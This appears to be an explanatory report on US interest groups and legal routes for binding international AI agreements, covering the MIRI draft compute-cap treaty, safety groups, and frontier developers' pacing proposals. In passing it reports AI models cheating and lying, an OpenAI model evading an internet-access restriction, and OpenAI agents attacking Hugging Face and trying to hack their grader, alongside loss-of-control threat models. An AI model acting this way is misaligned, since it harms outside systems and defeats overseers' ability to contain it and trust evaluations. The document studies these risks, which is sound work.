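# Interest groups for and against US participation in binding AI agreements

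## What a binding AI agreement would need from Washington

A binding international AI agreement creates legal obligations between governments about how they, or the companies under their authority, build and use AI. Pledges and dialogues create no legal obligations, even when presidents announce them. Proposals range from a duty to report serious accidents to a shared limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Because the strongest developers are American and Chinese, the debate in Washington is mostly about an agreement between those two countries, with or without others.

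By early December 2026, nobody had reported a binding AI agreement with US participation. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but the Senate has never voted on it. The convention mainly places duties on public bodies, leaves out national security work, and does not limit how capable a model may become.

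The organised interests with a stake in whether the United States joins a binding AI agreement include AI safety groups, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), their investors, chipmakers, defense contractors, think tanks and unions. Their influence depends first on the rules by which the country takes on legal obligations.

### Three legal routes

The only route the Constitution describes is the treaty, which Article II lets the president make if two thirds of the senators present agree. The president's negotiators sign a text and the president sends it to the Senate. If the Senate passes a resolution of consent, the president can then ratify the treaty. The Senate's vote only permits ratification, though news reports often describe the Senate as ratifying treaties. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve, so 34 can block a treaty. The House of Representatives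 has no vote.

A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in each house of Congress. Presidents have used this route for most modern trade agreements, and also for arms control. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missile launchers by joint resolution. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires either a treaty or new legislation before a president can limit US armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Nobody has settled whether a ceiling on AI training would count as such a limit.

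Most bills need more than an ordinary majority to get through the Senate. Senators can prolong debate indefinitely (filibuster) unless three fifths of the whole membership, or 60 senators, vote to end it, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Once debate ends, the bill itself needs only a simple majority. Congress has sometimes exempted trade agreements from the filibuster in advance by promising a quick vote without amendments, but its last general law of that kind lapsed in 2021. Supporters therefore need seven fewer Senate votes for a congressional-executive agreement than for a treaty, but they must also win a vote in the House.

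The president can make an executive agreement without a new vote in Congress, using either the office's own constitutional powers or a law Congress has already passed, and the agreement can bind the country internationally. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up this way, and a channel for AI accidents could be too. Limiting private companies this way would be much harder, because an executive agreement cannot override a statute, create a crime or spend money that Congress has not provided. A later president can also drop it. A president might try to stretch existing emergency or export laws to cover AI training, but the companies would probably sue.

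| Route | Who votes | Votes needed if every member votes | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Senate | 67 | 34 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement | House and Senate | 218 in the House; 60 in the Senate to end debate, then a majority | 218 representatives or 41 senators |
| Executive agreement | Nobody | None | Congress, afterwards, by passing a law or withholding money |
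| Implementing legislation, where an agreement needs it | House and Senate | Same as for a congressional-executive agreement | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

### Where a lobby can act

A treaty can bind the United States towards other countries and still have little effect inside it (the table's last row). In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that if a treaty does not take effect by itself, courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes legislation to implement it. A serious AI limit would need such legislation because inspectors would need a right to enter privately owned data centers, companies would want protection for their trade secrets, and some agency would need staff and the power to impose penalties.

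Supporters who have found 67 senators for a treaty must then also win a House majority for that bill. The debate shifts from whether to have a limit to who is exempt from it, where the threshold lies and who pays. The regulated companies know more about these matters than congressional staff do, and few voters follow the debate. For example, the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and it included a clause that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A congressional-executive agreement can combine both steps in one bill, which is part of its appeal.

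Lobbying starts long before any of these votes. Officials from several departments first have to agree on a negotiating mandate, which sets out what the United States will ask for and what it will refuse to discuss. A chipmaker that persuades the Commerce Department to keep chip sales out of the negotiations has won a major concession without a public vote. Congress can urge a president to negotiate but cannot conduct the negotiations, so a president who does not want an agreement can choose not to seek one.

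A finished treaty then goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair decides whether to schedule hearings. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take over the committee chairs in January 2027. Treaties do not expire at the end of a Congress as bills do, so they can wait for decades, as the Genocide Convention did from 1949 to 1986. If the committee acts, senators can attach conditions. A reservation changes what the United States accepts, while an understanding states how it interprets a disputed phrase. Either can be added by a simple majority, although the treaty itself needs two thirds. Opponents who lack the 34 votes to defeat a treaty may therefore find 51 for a condition that the other country will refuse.

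After the floor vote and the implementing law, Congress would still have to approve funding every year. In 2011 it put a clause in a spending law that barred NASA and the White House science office from using their money for bilateral work with China, and it renewed the bar on NASA for years afterwards. A similar clause could stop American officials from taking part in joint AI inspections while the agreement stayed formally in force. The process favours lobbies that want no agreement, because they need to win at only one of these stages.

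### Why a small group can beat a large public

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a policy would bring a group a total benefit V, and winning it takes a campaign costing C. A member who receives a fraction F of the benefit would profit from funding the whole campaign alone if F × V is greater than C. Someone often meets that condition in a small group with a few large members, but nobody does in a group of millions. Most people in the larger group wait for others to act, because each knows that their own contribution won't determine whether the benefit arrives.

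In a hypothetical case, an AI limit would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $20 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the limit would be worth having. But any one of the companies could sensibly spend $50 million to stop it, whereas a citizen with $100 at stake would have little reason to spend anything on lobbying for it. The companies also have lobbyists in every relevant office, which the public lacks.

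Olson's logic describes a tendency, with well-known exceptions. Large groups do organise when membership brings a private benefit, as with a union that bargains for its members, or when a few rich donors care enough to pay for everyone. A scandal or an accident can also keep a diffuse public attentive long enough for a law to pass. AI is also a complicated case because the companies do not all want the same thing. A developer that wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do too, might gain from a binding limit, while a company that sells chips to all of them might lose.

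In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a game on two levels, in which a negotiator must deal with both the foreign government and the legislators and interest groups whose approval the deal will need at home. He used the term "win-set" for all the deals that would pass at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

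If the two governments were bargaining over the number of inspections a year, and the Senate would not trust a treaty with fewer than 10 while the leadership in Beijing would not tolerate more than 15, any number from 10 to 15 could work. A lobby could eliminate that overlap without opposing an agreement as such, by convincing 34 senators that anything below 20 would let China cheat. The two-thirds rule makes this easier because it shrinks the American win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified, to whatever the 67th senator will accept. Putnam also noted that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that a weaker text would fail at home, but if the win-set shrinks further, the talks can end without a deal. The chief negotiator's preferences also matter, since a deal that the president dislikes will not reach the Senate, even if the Senate would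 have passed it.

### Where US policy stands

President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, mainly citing competition with China. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set out the administration's rejection of global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Trump pushed back and that the White House did not want to lose the American edge over China. Later that month, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of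 accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Trump has been more open to talking with Beijing. After a conversation with President Xi Jinping in May, he said the two had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", in areas including biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The advocacy essay *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) presented this as a major step towards agreements, but what followed was more modest.

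Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit in late September. In preparation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on an AI alert channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two governments created a Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

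"Super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for the technology, here means AI in general, not systems that far exceed human ability. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. The difference is trivial, but it is a reminder that these are two parallel statements and not one signed text.

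Neither statement sets any limits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts in the report thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. A week later, the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) also acknowledged the summit's progress. The best reading of Trump's statements so far seems to be that he accepts warnings and discussion but not joint restraint, which is consistent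 with both parts of the headline.

At home the administration chose self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its four layers of controls and audits:

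- Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
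- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that repairs happen.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. None of these commitments has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the text names no auditors. The accord may not have changed much inside the companies, since several of the practices were already in place there, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Those practices had not always worked. In August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

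The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. People interpreted that line according to what they wanted. Basu reported that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation, and Trump's own remarks fit that conclusion better. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitments as a path to a self-regulatory standard, though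 one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The accord matters for an international agreement mostly because a later treaty could build on its practices. For example, a treaty could make outside audits compulsory and open to foreign checking. At present, no government, including the companies' own, requires these audits.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models, alongside the direct alert channel. A week later the talks were still pending, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds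 Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met on November 19. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, so it is uncertain whether the November deadline was met.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about weapons, which is public mainly through Bessent's description of it on CNBC the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover little beyond the decision to begin an attack. The understanding resembles the statement that Xi and President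 Joe Biden made in November 2024 about keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither has a published means of verification that would let each side confirm the other was complying.

Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

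## AI safety groups that want a binding international limit

Several AI safety groups want the joint restraint that Trump has so far refused. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could escape human control and kill everyone. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on this danger since the early 2000s. Four of its researchers drafted an agreement with a long commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a shorter defence of it under the same title in 2026.

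An automated process adjusts an AI model's billions of numerical weights until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those weights how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and people might get no chance to correct a superintelligence that did the same. Scher and colleagues wrote that "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values" and that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". They pointed out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

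Experts disagree about whether the risk is as high as 10%. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI researchers cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could still accept the argument, but would have to weigh the risk against the medical and economic benefits that a long halt would delay.

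### Why a domestic slowdown might not be enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in December that a government could not reduce AI risk enough by slowing only its own companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that "in order to get risk very small, many years of slowdown are required". The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that the United States would probably need a deal with China.

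A domestic slowdown is not enough if making superintelligence safe takes longer than the American lead over China lasts, because once Chinese developers catch up, American restraint no longer determines when superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain about six months, which would be a tenth of the time needed if safety took five years. They added that a deal between only the United States and China would run into the same problem later, since developers elsewhere could catch up within a couple of years.

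Lifland also estimated the effect of a milder domestic rule, Amodei's proposal to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. If the rule took effect in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates illustrate the argument more than they prove it, because they are medians from the group's own model and have wide ranges around them.

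Lifland would prefer that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He named the MIRI draft as one possible deal. He would have American developers resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without falling behind.

The essay that Lifland was answering, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He does want coordination with China on safety, along with export controls and a slower pace at home. A week later he was more open to a pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz,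 2026) reported that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.

The main remaining disagreement is over how long it will take to make AI safe. If developers need only another year or so, a domestic slowdown might be enough, especially if export controls extend the American lead. Lifland doubts that they will have a reliable method within a year or two, even with AI systems doing much of the safety research. He and Amodei also disagree about who should move first. Lifland expects an American pause to make a deal more likely, while Amodei fears that it would help China. Neither has much direct evidence of how the Chinese leadership would respond.

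Advocates of a ban think China would have its own reasons to agree to one. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This argument would persuade only leaders who believe the technology can't be controlled. Trump sees superintelligence as a prize, and in September he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

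### The MIRI draft agreement

Advocates had proposed a treaty limit on computing power before the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft is much more detailed, although Scher and colleagues present its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

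The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Members could buy AI chips from one another under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse sales to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without becoming a formal party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

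Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft's practical limits apply to compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Total compute used in training | Rule under the MIRI draft |
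|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the limit is still low. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Frontier developers would have to stop training new general models at their usual scale, though they could keep selling access to existing ones.

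To enforce these limits, the draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at an optimistic level of efficiency, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model, but would need a long time to train a banned one.

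A limit on compute alone would weaken every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored training run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable or that would undermine verification, and it would allow medium-sized training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. The MIRI researchers call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

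Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of declared jobs to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If they could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch off the AI hardware. The MIRI researchers expect intelligence agencies to find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but concede that clusters below 100 could be quite hard to locate. National security analysts disagree about whether any such system would catch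 a determined cheat.

American companies would have to give the technical body supervised access to their training code and data, and a Chinese inspector could refuse any American training run above 10²² FLOP. American inspectors would have the same power in China, but opponents in the Senate would probably talk mostly about the Chinese veto. Chipmakers would have to accept tracking of every AI chip from the factory onward and possibly a cap on yearly production. Large data centers could remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

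Congress would have to write the bans on training and research into American law, along with the inspection powers and penalties that any serious limit would need. As precedents, the MIRI researchers cite the law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone. They also suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. The chemical weapons law came 18 months after the Senate consented to the convention, so to meet a 120-day deadline, Congress would probably have to act before the AI agreement took effect. Researchers could also challenge the research ban under the First Amendment. Another likely dispute is over the power of the technical body's head to tighten some limits immediately for 30 days,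 before either government has approved the change.

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt financial markets. They also accept that neither government yet has the will to sign it, and suggest starting with transparency measures. But waiting would make the agreement harder to design. The draft mainly controls training, and the researchers concede in its commentary that once existing models can do much of AI research, governments would also need more invasive controls on how people run them. In August 2025 they did not think models had clearly reached that point. By November 2026 Amodei was warning that models might soon build their successors without human involvement, so a text negotiated in 2027 would probably have to be more intrusive than the draft.

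### Groups that want a ban and groups that want domestic rules

Safety groups largely agree about the dangers but ask Congress for different things. Where a group has campaigned mainly on domestic policy, its position on a binding agreement is inferred from those campaigns.

| Group | Main request | Position on a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An international halt to progress towards superintelligence | Stated: has published a draft |
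| ControlAI | A global prohibition on superintelligence | Stated: wants one, with national bans as a first step |
| PauseAI | A pause in training the most powerful general models | Stated: wants a treaty |
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until scientists and the public are satisfied | Inferred: would support one, since a lasting ban needs other countries |
| Alliance for Secure AI | A "more measured approach" than an outright ban | Stated: wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi |
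| Encode | State and federal safety laws | Inferred: would probably support one that built on those laws |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal safety rules, and freedom for states to pass their own | Inferred: same as Encode |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety laws and tighter control of chips | Inferred: would favour some limits, but not necessarily a long halt |

ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has briefed a combined total of more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. If all those messages went to Congress, each of its 535 members would have received about 365 on average. This is a substantial effort for a young campaign, but the figures do not show how many legislators it persuaded. ControlAI also refuses to support measures that do not reduce the extinction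 risk, such as moratoriums on data centers, so it cannot easily join local campaigns against data centers.

In Britain, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as the first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the group, but Out-Law News noted that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

In an older essay, ControlAI's US director Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe criticised people who want AI progress to stop but campaign only for what seems feasible. These people fear that an extreme demand would damage their credibility on modest ones. If everyone who privately favours a halt reasons this way, legislators will never learn how many people want one.

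The groups that put domestic rules first have had some success, though. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped fight a proposed ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the bar from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The safety groups share the credit with governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups, who also opposed the bar. No proposal for an international ban has had nearly as much support in the Senate.

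The proposal in Congress closest to the ban groups' programme is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the president would still have to negotiate them.

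The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That threshold is much lower than MIRI's and might cover models that companies already sell. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar without endorsing the ban, Roll Call reported. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. A group can therefore want a binding international agreement without supporting a domestic ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, similarly asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

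Groups that want both domestic limits and an international agreement have to decide which to pursue first. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as quoted in NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026), and Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. But a president who has imposed nothing at home has less to offer Beijing and will find it harder to show that American companies would comply. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that starting at home may be good in practice. Domestic audits and reporting would also provide something to verify under a later treaty, so the groups working on them may be helping the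 groups that want a ban, whether or not they share that goal.

### Religious and populist allies

Groups seeking a ban found their widest support outside technology with a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* listed five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them, and disclosed that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.

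The signatories spanned an unusual political range. Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. A treaty would need many Republican votes even in a Senate that Democrats control, and Moore and Beck can reach conservatives who would seldom listen to a research institute in Berkeley.

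The statement did not commit its signatories to supporting a treaty. Its one-sentence demand does not mention China, inspections or who would enforce the prohibition. A signatory could support a new American law, an international agreement or military pressure on foreign laboratories without contradicting it.

Bannon has kept campaigning, but for different measures. In September 2026 he and Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute hosted in Washington for several hundred people, including religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Stan (2026), in *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*, reported that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and asked for executive action instead. He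 also wanted to cut China off from American chips, whereas the MIRI draft would normally allow chip sales between members. He might accept using a cut-off to pressure China into negotiating, but he would have to end it to get the deal in the MIRI draft.

Bannon's example does not show what the other signatories would do. If a treaty reached the Senate, Mullen's support could matter more than Bannon's, because senators would want to hear from military leaders whether the United States could detect cheating. Mullen made that kind of case in 2010, when he testified for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

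## Frontier developers that want paced development

Several of the companies that a binding agreement would regulate have asked governments to help slow them down. They want pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Congress would find it harder to dismiss a limit that the regulated companies had requested. But so far the companies have described the American laws they want in much more detail than they have described any agreement with China.

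### The July employee letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

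The signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. Two days later the count had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison put it at 1,324 in early August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Signing did not commit a signer's employer to anything, although Amodei's signature comes close to committing Anthropic.

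Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of recent government action. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies already knew that the government could hold back a model, but the signers wanted a way to slow all frontier developers, including those abroad.

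The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for mechanisms that would allow coordination later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A senator could meet their request by funding research on how to measure AI progress or inspect data centers, and still vote against a treaty. The letter is more useful as evidence of why developers want outside help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus in the industry that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

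### Amodei's plan

By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for this change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

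His other reason was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days in July. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident showed that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

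Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
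3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Only the third step would involve China, and it is the vaguest. The first step could still help an international agreement, because evaluators who work inside a company see much more than an inspector who visits a data center. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the United States and China would each want people with similar access inside the other's companies. Anthropic cannot arrange that, and its commitment does not give a foreign government any rights.

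Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, so even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The safety groups that want a treaty mostly expect this research to take longer.

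In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the 60- to 90-day wait whose effects the AI Futures Project estimated. He would also let the government block risky training. All of this could become American law without any foreign government's agreement.

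In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. By November, the proposed powers extended to training, which most treaty proposals would also control. Safety groups still want much stricter limits. The MIRI draft, for example, would ban new training at a tenth of the compute threshold in Anthropic's June proposal.

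The November plan would also leave states mostly free to go further than federal law, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei on both points. Both provisions make the plan less attractive to companies that would accept federal rules mainly to escape state ones.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

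On November 30, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, so they were not proposing a halt.

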